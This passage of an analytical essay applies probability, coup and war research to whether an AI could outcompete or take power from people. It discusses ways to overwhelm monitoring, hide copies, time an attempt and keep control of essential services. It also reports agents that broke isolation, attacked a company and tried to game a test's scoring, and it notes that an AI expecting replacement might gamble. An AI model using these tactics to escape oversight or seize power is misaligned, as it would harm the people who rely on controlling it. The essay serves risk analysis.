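In January 2017, its successor Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading professionals, two of whom had also played against Claudico. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each hand twice, giving Libratus the cards against one professional that another professional held against it. Libratus won about $1.77 million in chips, and all four professionals lost.

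Libratus won an average of about $14.70 per hand in a game where the larger of the two compulsory bets was $100. The developers reported 99.98 percent confidence that the win was not luck. If the hands were independent, this implies that luck moved the result of a typical hand by about $1,400, roughly a hundred times as much as skill did. Libratus's IC was therefore about 0.01, half that of the 51 percent bettor. It would have finished ahead in about 54 percent of 100-hand sessions and about 85 percent of 10,000-hand sessions.

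So a program can be clearly better than some of the best specialists in the world while its advantage is almost invisible in any one hand. If the match had lasted a single evening, the professionals might well have won and concluded that they were better. A short trial will be similarly misleading for any AI whose advantage appears only over thousands of decisions, such as one that negotiates slightly better prices than its rivals.

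### Reinvesting the winnings

The bettor in the table always bets $1. Someone who bets a share of their capital can grow it much faster, since each win increases the size of later bets. In 1956, the physicist John Kelly worked out which share gives the fastest long-run growth. For even-money bets, it equals the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 2 percent for the 51 percent bettor.

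A win then multiplies the capital by 1.02 and a loss multiplies it by 0.98. The average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

0.51 ln(1.02) + 0.49 ln(0.98) ≈ 0.0002.

Capital doubles when its total log growth reaches ln 2, or about 0.693, which typically takes about 3,500 bets. With the same skill, a person who can place ten such bets a day needs almost a year to double their capital, while a system that can place 3,500 a day needs one day.

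The growth is uneven, and after 3,500 bets there is still about a 28 percent chance that the bettor has less than at the start. If the bettor carries on, there is about a 50 percent chance that the capital will at some point fall to half its original size. With larger stakes of 4 percent, the capital doesn't grow at all in the long run, and with stakes of 10 percent it typically halves every 230 bets, even though the bettor has the advantage in every one. An AI that bet too much in its hurry could lose to a slower opponent who took smaller risks.

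The calculation also assumes there are always more bets of the right size. At one doubling a day, $1 million would become about $1 quadrillion in a month, which is more than all the world's households own. Long before then, the bettor would run out of people willing to bet. Similarly, the trading firms could not reinvest their profits in more out-of-date prices. Compounding is therefore most dangerous where winning creates new opportunities, as when passwords from one computer open several others.

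### Trying again

Sometimes a party needs only one success. If it makes ten independent attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 97 percent.

Benefiting from many attempts requires someone to recognise the success. A thief trying keys knows when the door opens. A forecaster who makes ten different predictions has probably made a good one but can't tell which it is until the event happens, so extra predictions are worth much less.

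It also requires failure to have no consequences. Suppose each failed attempt has some chance of alerting the opponent, who then prevents all further attempts. The table shows how this affects a party that makes up to ten attempts in sequence, each with a 30 percent chance of success.

| Chance that a failure raises the alarm | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 20% | 68% |
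| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Detection matters even more when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. With a 1 percent chance per attempt and no risk of an alarm, at least one of 300 attempts succeeds about 95 percent of the time. If each failure has a 5 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance of success never exceeds about 17 percent, however many attempts the party plans. Ordinary monitoring can therefore protect difficult targets well, even if it misses 19 failures out of 20.

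Acting in parallel removes much of this protection. If a party makes all ten attempts at once, an alarm comes too late to prevent the others. If each failure has a 20 percent chance of raising an alarm, the party still has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but also a 78 percent chance of raising at least one alarm. Simultaneous attempts therefore suit a party that no longer needs secrecy once it has succeeded, and are much less suitable if people could undo the success by changing a password or switching off a machine.

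Attempts are also often less independent than they look. For example, a method may have a 30 percent success rate because half of the targets are immune to it and it works 60 percent of the time on the rest. Ten attempts on one target will then produce at least one success only about 50 percent of the time. If the method instead always works on 30 percent of targets and never on the others, repeating it on the same target adds nothing.

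### When a thousand copies count as two

Anyone with an AI model and enough computers can run thousands of copies of it, which no one can do with a skilled person. The copies can watch and act in many places at once, but they have learned the same things and probably share many of the same misconceptions.

A formula from survey statistics, which *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies to groups of AI agents, shows what this costs. If n results have a correlation of ρ with each other, they contain as much information as

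n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The table applies this to the 51 percent bettor's 10,000 bets.

| Correlation between results | The 10,000 bets count as | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 909 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 53% |

Hardly anyone would notice a correlation of 0.01 between errors, but it takes away most of the benefit of breadth. Small independent errors cancel out over thousands of bets, while even a small shared error does not. A party with a larger advantage per decision loses less because it needs less breadth.

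Researchers have measured much higher correlations between language models, though mostly when the models answer the same question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 of an independent judge, and at that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6.

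Models' errors seem even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

This comparison probably exaggerates the models' shared misconceptions. If three perfect forecasters all give an event a 50 percent chance, they will all be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, whichever way it turns out. Their errors are perfectly correlated because they all come from chance in the event itself. Some of the 0.77 must come from this, and the human figure comes from earlier research on other questions. Even so, asking a second model about the same event adds little.

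Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used test results from hundreds of models to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of such questions, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Agreement was generally higher between models that shared characteristics and between more accurate models. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike, which would limit how much an AI could gain by consulting others.

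*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and the studies of judges and forecasters all compare different models answering the same question. Copies of one model would probably agree even more. Copies that make different decisions in different places should have less correlated results, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. A shared false belief could still affect all of them. If every copy misunderstands how banks check transfers, a thousand attempts at a thousand banks may all fail.

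*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and its results show the difference between retrying and voting. The best model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Without a way to check answers, a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. If someone could check each answer, the 15 models together could reach 98.4 percent, the share of questions that at least one of them got right.

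Voting works better when wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that open-ended reasoning can go wrong in many ways. If 30 percent of attempts reach the right answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 10 percent, the right answer wins the vote even though most attempts fail. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends checking the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting them.

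Copies that read the same information can also share its errors. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) models many agents reading the same evidence. Suppose a report is wrong by about 3 points and each copy misreads it by about 4, so that a single copy is typically wrong by 5 points. If the copies' misreadings have a correlation of 0.5, the average of infinitely many copies will still be wrong by about 4.1 points. If the misreadings were independent, the error would fall to 3 points, and only a better report could reduce it further.

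An opponent can exploit a shared weakness repeatedly. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that researchers had found with a computer's help. The program was generally much better than him, and a human champion would have learned from the first defeat or two. If thousands of copies of one AI were active at once, an opponent who found such a weakness could use it against all of them until somebody fixed it.

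Copies also share their successes. If one copy finds a flaw in a program that a million offices use, the others can exploit it as soon as they learn of it.

### Contests that happen only once

Breadth doesn't help if everything depends on one bet. An AI with a 51 percent chance of winning a single all-or-nothing contest would still lose almost half the time. The formula for a single contest then applies, and only a larger gap in skill or less noise can improve its odds.

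Many contests that happen once consist of thousands of smaller ones, though. An election campaign, for example, involves a great many separate conversations. Suppose an AI talks to a million voters and wins over 1 percent more of them than a human campaign would. It gains 10,000 votes, and luck in the individual conversations changes that number by only a few hundred at most. That would decide a close election. But a recession or a scandal can change the minds of far more voters at once, and having more conversations doesn't average out the effect of such events.

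So whether one large contest offers breadth depends on where its noise comes from. If the noise comes from many small independent events, a party that handles each slightly better will usually win, but if it comes from one large event, that party needs luck to win.

### How much can a person attend to?

Handling thousands of small events at once takes attention, and people have little of it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

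They base this number on many different tasks. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. In memory competitions, a champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so this comes to about 18 bits per second. Professional players of StarCraft, a fast computer game, manage about 10 bits per second. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits per second in simple reaction tests to 30–50 for recognising objects.

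Our senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than we use. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the difference to the senses working in parallel while deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. At a noisy party, a person can follow only one conversation at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimated limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Counting the signals that keep a person upright would give a much higher estimate. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for strategy.

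We can compare this with an AI by measuring its writing the way Zheng and Meister measure a typist's. At the 65 tokens per second mentioned earlier, a language model writes about 49 words, or 240 bits, per second. One copy therefore writes at 24 times the typist's rate, and a thousand copies would write a thousand times as much as one. The comparison doesn't measure the quality of the text, and a model's writing may be more predictable than a person's, so the true ratio is probably lower.

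Groups of people have more attention than individuals. A company with a thousand employees can follow a thousand conversations, but decisions involving several departments usually have to go through a few managers, who can each attend to one thing at a time. An AI might have a similar bottleneck if one copy had to coordinate all the others, but copies can exchange written messages much faster than managers can hold meetings.

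An attacker can also exploit limited attention. Suppose a security team can investigate 50 warnings a day. An intruder who sets off one warning will probably be caught. An AI intruder running a thousand copies of itself could set off 5,000 in a day, and the team could investigate only 1 percent of them. The team would know that something was wrong, but not which warnings mattered.

### AlphaStar without its view of the whole map

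Researchers can measure how much wider attention helps by removing it. StarCraft II players build an economy and command an army at the same time, on a map much larger than the screen. They see detail only where they point the camera, so a battle in one corner can distract them from an attack on another.

In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won all ten of its StarCraft II test games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. According to DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar*, the program made about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, though some of its bursts were faster. It could not see enemy units hidden from its own units, but it could see details of every visible unit on the map at once, without moving a camera.

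DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, as human players do, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a transport with a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and each time the program turned its whole army around to deal with it.

Gaming journalists saw the AI's loss as proof that the wide view had mattered. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* said the AI lost "when one of the AI's superhuman advantages was disabled". DeepMind instead credited AlphaStar's wins to better decisions, because the camera version was almost as strong on the company's internal ranking.

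One game can't settle this, because even if the camera version could beat MaNa four times out of five, it would still lose one game in five. The camera version had also trained for only seven days. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a later experiment that gives better evidence. The researchers trained two early versions of AlphaStar to imitate human games, one with a camera and one without, and tested both against the game's built-in computer opponent. The version without a camera won 96 percent of its games, and the version with one won 87 percent.

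The formula for a single contest converts these results to an advantage of about 0.9σ for the wide view, enough to win about 73 percent of games against an otherwise equal player without it. This assumes the advantage would be the same against a person as against a simple computer opponent, which nobody has tested. The wide view could be worth more against a person, who might be easier to distract than a program.

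Wide attention helped AlphaStar but was not essential. The final version saw StarCraft II through a limited camera view, could make no more than 22 actions every five seconds, and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the European server. About 90,000 players were ranked there, so perhaps 180 were as good or better.

Vinyals and colleagues note that they did not measure whether opponents could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, because it played anonymously. MaNa told DeepMind that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Breadth is therefore also limited in contests against people who learn, because unlike a coin, which has the same odds on every bet, an opponent in the hundredth game may have studied the previous 99.

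### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, many AI agents acted together although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. It was testing how well they could find and exploit flaws in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

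The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake. They divided up the work, and one agent became a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

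The incident is the best evidence so far that AI agents can get results by working in large numbers, but it also shows how much effort a shared error can waste. Hundreds of agents all believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and for days they spent much of their effort trying to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check, and a shortcut that the agents found within hours would have worked.

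The scale also made it harder for people to work out what had happened. If the average message had 50 words, one person reading at 240 words a minute would need about 240 hours to read all 70,000 messages, not counting the agents' own much longer records. METR had more than a thousand of these records and had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its investigators therefore checked summaries of the agents' activity rather than reading most of it themselves.

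## Does chance protect those who already hold power?

A bettor who wins 51 percent of $1 bets will almost certainly be ahead after 10,000 of them, but only if the bettor can keep playing while in debt. A bettor who starts with $10 and has to stop when it runs out has about a 67 percent chance of going broke. With $100 at the start, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

An AI trying to take power from people could have the same problem. A challenger that starts small can be better than the incumbent, which already holds the power or resources, and still lose everything in an early run of bad luck, while the incumbent can usually survive some losses.

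### One newcomer among a thousand

Biologists have a model of this that the statistician Patrick Moran described in 1958. The population has a fixed size, and at each step one individual reproduces and one dies. Suppose a newcomer arrives whose type reproduces slightly faster than the existing type. If nothing else changes, one of the two types will eventually take over the population.

Let N be the size of the population, i the number of newcomers at the start, and w their rate of reproduction relative to everyone else's. The newcomers' type takes over with probability

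P = (1 − w^(−i)) / (1 − w^(−N)).

The formula comes from the gambler's-ruin problem, which is to find the chance that a gambler wins all of an opponent's money before going broke. When there are more newcomers, one of them is more likely to reproduce but also more likely to die, and these effects cancel. So whenever the number of newcomers changes, the odds that it rises rather than falls are w to 1, however many there are. If w is 1.01, the number rises in 50.25 percent of changes, as if the newcomers were betting $1 at a time with a tiny advantage.

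Each extra newcomer at the start therefore adds 1/w times as much to the chance of a takeover as the one before it. Adding up these shrinking contributions gives the formula. The table shows the results for a population of 1,000.

| Newcomers at the start | No advantage | 1 percent advantage | 10 percent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 61% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
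| 300 | 30% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A single newcomer with a 1 percent advantage dies out 99 times in 100, because it rarely survives long enough for the advantage to matter. Chance is therefore most dangerous to a small challenger. As a rough rule, a challenger is fairly safe once its starting number is well above 1 divided by its advantage, which means well above 100 for a 1 percent advantage and well above 10 for a 10 percent advantage.

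The incumbent's size has little effect on the chance of a takeover. If the population were a million instead of a thousand, 100 newcomers with a 1 percent advantage would still take over about 63 percent of the time. A larger size mainly delays the takeover. The 51 percent bettor wins 2 cents per bet on average, so turning $100 into $1,000 takes about 45,000 bets, while turning it into $1 million takes about 50 million. During that time, the incumbent could notice the newcomer's gains and change the rules.

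If the newcomers were 1 percent worse at reproducing instead of 1 percent better, 100 of them would take over only about once in 13,000 attempts. A challenger may well be at a disadvantage while it is small, even if it would have an advantage once it grew. Few people will join a rebellion of ten, for example, but many might join one that already controls half the country. Moran's model leaves this out, because the newcomers' advantage is the same at every size.

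### Plans that need every step to succeed

Incumbents are also safer when a challenger's plan has many steps. If a plan needs ten steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

With twenty steps, the chance falls to 12 percent. To complete ten steps 90 percent of the time, the planner would need to succeed at each one about 99 percent of the time.

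A planner who can retry each step once completes all ten steps about 90 percent of the time. If half of the first failures expose the plan and end it, the chance falls to about 57 percent.

These calculations assume that the steps are independent, which can make a plan look less likely to succeed than it is. Suppose half of the AIs that might attempt a takeover succeed at each step 99 percent of the time, and the other half 81 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 90 percent. The stronger AIs complete all ten steps 90 percent of the time and the weaker ones 12 percent of the time, so the average chance of completing the plan is 51 percent, compared with 35 percent if the steps were independent.

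Defenders may also need several steps to go right. To stop an AI, someone may have to notice a problem, persuade a superior that it is serious, get permission to act and shut down the right machines. If each step works 90 percent of the time, the whole response works only about 66 percent of the time.

### Why weaker parties take risks

Chance can also help the challenger. Suppose someone with $100 needs $200 and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 numbers are red. If they bet $1 at a time, they will reach $200 before going broke only about once in 38,000 tries, but if they bet the whole $100 at once, they will succeed about 47 percent of the time.

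Many small bets favour the side with the advantage, so weaker parties do better with a few large gambles. Ice hockey teams that are behind in the last minute often replace their goalkeeper with an extra attacker, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. An AI that expected people to replace it soon might have a similar reason to gamble.

Noise therefore helps whichever side is worse at the contest, which is not always the side with fewer resources. A small AI with an advantage should avoid all-or-nothing contests until it has grown. Incumbents who are better than their challengers should avoid them too, but those who are worse have less to lose from them.

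A challenger can also choose when to act. Suppose an incumbent's lead averages 2 points, with a monthly standard deviation of 1 point. The incumbent is ahead in about 98 percent of months. But if the months are independent, the weakest month in a hundred is typically about 2.5 points below the average, so a challenger who waits for it will usually find the incumbent slightly behind.

Crises produce such months. Lenin's party could not have overthrown a secure tsar, but three years of war had exhausted the Russian army and emptied the shops, and the party was ready when the government lost control. An AI might be better than people at waiting, since it would not grow old or lose interest. It would still have to recognise the right moment, and people might replace it before that moment came.

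Finally, an incumbent has to survive every attempt. If 100 newcomers arrive one after another and each has a 1 percent chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, the same as when all 100 arrive together. In 1984, the Irish Republican Army bombed a hotel where Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was staying, but failed to kill her. It announced that it had to be lucky only once, whereas she would have to be lucky always. The group never did kill her, and better security probably helped. She left office six years later because her own party turned against her. The 63 percent figure doesn't apply when the incumbent learns from earlier attempts, because the attempts are then no longer independent.

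### The paradox of power

A smaller side can also gain by fighting harder. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer noted that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, though one might expect the strong to grow ever stronger. He argued that this happens because the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into the conflict.

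In a simplified example, two villages with 60 and 40 workers share a valley. Each worker either farms, adding one unit of food to the valley's harvest, or fights. The villages divide the harvest in proportion to their numbers of fighters. If each has 25 workers fight, neither can get more food by changing its number of fighters. The other 50 workers produce 50 units, and each village takes 25.

The smaller village has 40 percent of the workers but gets half the food, because it uses 63 percent of its workers as fighters while the larger village uses only 42 percent. Neither can get more food by changing its number of fighters. If the larger village added one, its share of the harvest would rise to 51 percent, but the harvest would shrink by one unit, leaving the village with slightly less food.

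Hirshleifer adds that the richer side gains if the contest is decisive enough, meaning that a small lead in strength greatly raises the chance of winning. If the exponent in the earlier contest formula is 10 instead of 1, the smaller village sends all 40 of its workers to fight, but the larger one responds with about 44, and the smaller village's share of the harvest falls to 28 percent.

An AI would have no hospitals to run or pensions to pay, so it could put nearly everything it had into gaining power. Governments usually spend only a few percent of national income on defence. In a contest that is not very decisive, this difference could make up for much of the AI's initial lack of resources. But the paradox could also help people, who would have the stronger reason to fight hard if an AI became the richer side.

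### Half of all coups succeed

Coups are a good source of evidence because the challenger tries to take power from an incumbent within days. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

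| Region | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Coup attempts have become less common since the 1960s, but they are not clearly less likely to succeed. Between 2003 and 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded.

An incumbent with a 50 percent chance of surviving each coup attempt would survive three only one time in eight. But most incumbents are much safer than this suggests, because the data leave out plots that never became attempts. Powell and Thyne excluded plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse to arrest their opponents. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent for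 open attempts alone and 41 percent with conspiracies included. Even this leaves out plots that nobody discovered and officers who considered a coup but decided against it.

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* compares 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, with more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year). That is about one attempt for every 24 years of government, and one successful coup for every 49. Plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death, so they have good reason to wait until they expect to win. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* models the decision to attempt a coup together with its outcome, and finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone tries.

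Suppose 100 groups of officers would like to take power. Ten have a 50 percent chance of success, and the other ninety have a 2 percent chance. If only the ten stronger groups try, about five succeed and the recorded success rate is about 50 percent. If all 100 had tried, the rate would have been about 7 percent.

The selection effect makes the coup data a poor guide to how vulnerable a typical government is. But it also shows how a challenger benefits from choosing when to act. An AI that could judge its chances accurately, and could wait, would also try only when the odds were good. The coup data might then be a better guide to how often its attempts would succeed than to how often it would make them.

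Coup plotters also rarely start with little power, since by definition they already belong to the state, and many command soldiers. They resemble 100 or 300 newcomers in Moran's model rather than one. An AI with no official position would have much worse odds than a general, but an AI that already ran part of an army's communications might not.

### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studies why some coups succeed, using 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He sees coups as coordination games, in which people want to do what they expect others to do, rather than as battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins. Few officers want to be on the losing side or to fire on their colleagues, so they try to guess which side will win and join it.

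Two almost identical groups of officers can produce very different revolts. Suppose there are 100 officers. One will rebel alone, one will rebel if at least one other officer has, one will rebel if at least two others have, and so on up to 99. The first officer's revolt brings in the second, who brings in the third, until all 100 have joined. If the second officer instead needs two others to go first, the revolt ends with one rebel. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example for riots.

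In coordination games, then, a small accident can decide the result even when one side is much stronger. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, describes this happening in the Soviet Union in August 1991. The plotters had much more military power than their opponents, the supporters of Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side spread the message that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and cancelled their attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed.

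According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh therefore thinks plotters should try to make success look inevitable, for example by seizing the main radio station and announcing that everyone important has already joined. He also found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, which fits the theory because generals can influence what many other officers believe.

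Some of the evidence fits less well. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, as Orbach points out. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* mentions a 1967 coup attempt there in which the plotters created plenty of confusion, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers captured the state broadcaster and other media, but the coup failed after President Erdoğan appeared on television through a phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach's own example is a 1936 revolt in Tokyo by more than a thousand soldiers, which had some support among senior officers until the emperor ordered the army to put it down.

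In normal times, coordination protects incumbents very well. A tax collector obeys the finance minister partly because everyone else does, and anyone who stops obeying alone will lose their job. To displace an incumbent, an AI would have to change many people's expectations at the same time. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI systems might be good at this, at least in text, and an AI that controlled communications could forge messages from commanders. But most people would not expect others to side with an AI, and an incumbent who can still reach the public by any route may be able to correct what people believe, as in Turkey.

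### Wars that the weaker side won

Weaker countries have also won many wars. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of them. Its success rate rose over time, according to figures from his later book cited in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013).

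| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The ratio of five to one is less lopsided than it sounds. Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. A country with 3.2 times as many people and soldiers as its enemy would score 3.2 × 3.2 / 2, or about five. Some of the wars were much more unequal. In 1965, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam by this measure.

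Arreguín-Toft explains the results by strategy. He distinguishes direct approaches, which try to destroy the enemy's forces, from indirect ones, such as guerrilla warfare, which try to break the enemy's will to fight. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time. Wars of the second kind also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7, which gave the stronger side's public more time to lose patience.

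Weaker sides probably won less often than these figures suggest. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Data on troops or strategy were missing for many civil and colonial wars. As with militarized disputes, the most hopeless contests are missing because the weaker side gave in before a war began. Some weak sides may also have chosen guerrilla warfare because their mountains or forests already made them hard to defeat.

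Arreguín-Toft's theory also assumes that the stronger side attacked, so the weaker side was often defending its own territory rather than trying to displace an incumbent. When the United States left Vietnam in 1973, it had lost a war but was still the richest country in the world. These wars are better evidence that people could obstruct a stronger AI than that a weak AI could conquer a strong state.

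They also suggest that a weaker party can often win by lasting long enough. The side that can outlast the other could be a population that refuses to cooperate or an AI with copies of itself on computers that nobody has found.

### Starting size, survival and recovery

Whether chance protects people from an AI depends first on how large the AI is at the start. If an AI has only one copy, someone who finds it misbehaving can delete it, and a single discovered theft could cost the AI all its money. An AI with a thousand well-hidden copies and several sources of income could lose some of them and continue. An AI is therefore most vulnerable at the beginning, when people have the best opportunity to stop it.

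It also matters whether the challenger can survive a failure and try again. After his coup attempt in Munich failed in 1923, Adolf Hitler served less than a year of his prison sentence, and he became chancellor in 1933. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, served two years in prison and won the presidency in 1998. The Nazi government executed the leaders of the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. An AI could be in either position, depending on whether people could find and delete every copy.

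A visible failed attempt to take power usually helps the incumbent, who can then change their defences. Erdoğan dismissed tens of thousands of soldiers and officials after the 2016 coup attempt. People could learn even more from an AI's failed attempt, because engineers could run the captured system repeatedly in different situations, which nobody can do with a captured general. But visible failures don't always strengthen incumbents. Hugo Chávez became famous when he announced his surrender on television after his failed 1992 coup.

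An incumbent that can recover from a defeat is much safer than one that can't. Suppose a government faces 20 attempts to overthrow it, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If every success is permanent, the government has an 88 percent chance of losing power. If it can reverse four out of five successful attempts before the challenger is secure, the chance falls to 33 percent. Soviet plotters held Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 before he returned to office, but the attempt weakened him so much that he lost power by the end of the year.

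An AI that held power for seven days would still need to stop people from restoring old software, reconnecting power lines or sending in troops afterwards. People can make recovery easier in advance, for example by keeping offline backups. But they can do little if the AI's first success destroys their means of responding.

### Who is the incumbent when AI runs much of the economy?

All of this assumes that an AI tries to take power from people, but people might hand it over without a contest. Companies might gradually give AI systems the work of approving loans, scheduling freight and running power stations because the systems do it better or more cheaply. In Moran's model, a type with a 1 percent advantage that holds 300 of 1,000 positions eventually takes all of them about 95 percent of the time. If people had put AI systems in that position, the systems would have skipped the stage at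 which bad luck was most likely to eliminate them.

People who wanted to take back control would then be the challengers, and the incumbent's advantages would work against them. A government might need to find every important system, train replacement staff, keep food and electricity flowing during the change and persuade other countries to do the same. If the plan depended on ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working, it would have about a 35 percent chance of success. Businesses would also need to coordinate, because a bank that went back to human clerks while its rivals did not would probably lose customers.

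An AI that already ran essential services might not need anything like a coup, because it could refuse to hand them back. In an autocoup, a leader illegally extends their own hold on power. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that leaders who stage autocoups last significantly longer than those who come to power in ordinary coups. Autocoup leaders differ from such an AI in many ways, but both have the advantage of already being in place.

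AI systems can do the work without holding power, though. Accountants run a company's payroll, but the owners can still dismiss them. AI systems from competing companies may also have different goals, in which case 300 of them in 1,000 positions would not act as one party. Some could even help people control the others.

The important difference is whether people could manage without the systems. An electricity company that regularly practises running its grid by hand could switch off an AI that misbehaved, but one that dismissed its last human operators ten years ago might not be able to, even though it owned every machine.

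## Is the AI competing with unaided people, or with people who have AI too?

Most comparisons between AI and people leave out the help people could get from other AIs. Barak and Edelman think this is a mistake. They argue that by the time anyone builds an AI that could try to take power, people will have AI systems that can work as engineers, analysts and security experts. To succeed, the AI would have to be more powerful than people with those tools, not just more powerful than people are today. For example, an electricity company that had dismissed its last human operators might still use a different AI to take back its grid from the AI running it.

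Barak and Edelman compare a long-term AI that has its own strategies with people aided by short-term AI, whose work is quick to check. They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI for every job, including chief executive. The firms differ only in who sets the strategy, and Barak and Edelman think extra skill helps least with decisions that reach far ahead. They therefore expect the all-AI firm to have a small advantage, if any.

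Barak and Edelman also compare an AI that advises a firm's chief executive with an AI that is the chief executive. The adviser proposes a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive decides, then sees whether market share rises. An AI chief executive would instead choose a whole strategy, and its individual steps need not show any progress. They compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons that only an enormous tree of possible replies could explain. The owners would have to trust the AI blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to that.

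Kosoy replied that an AI could pose as a person or act through one, and that many people would volunteer to be its front in exchange for money and status. A firm that seemed to have a human chief executive with AI advisers might then be run by an AI.

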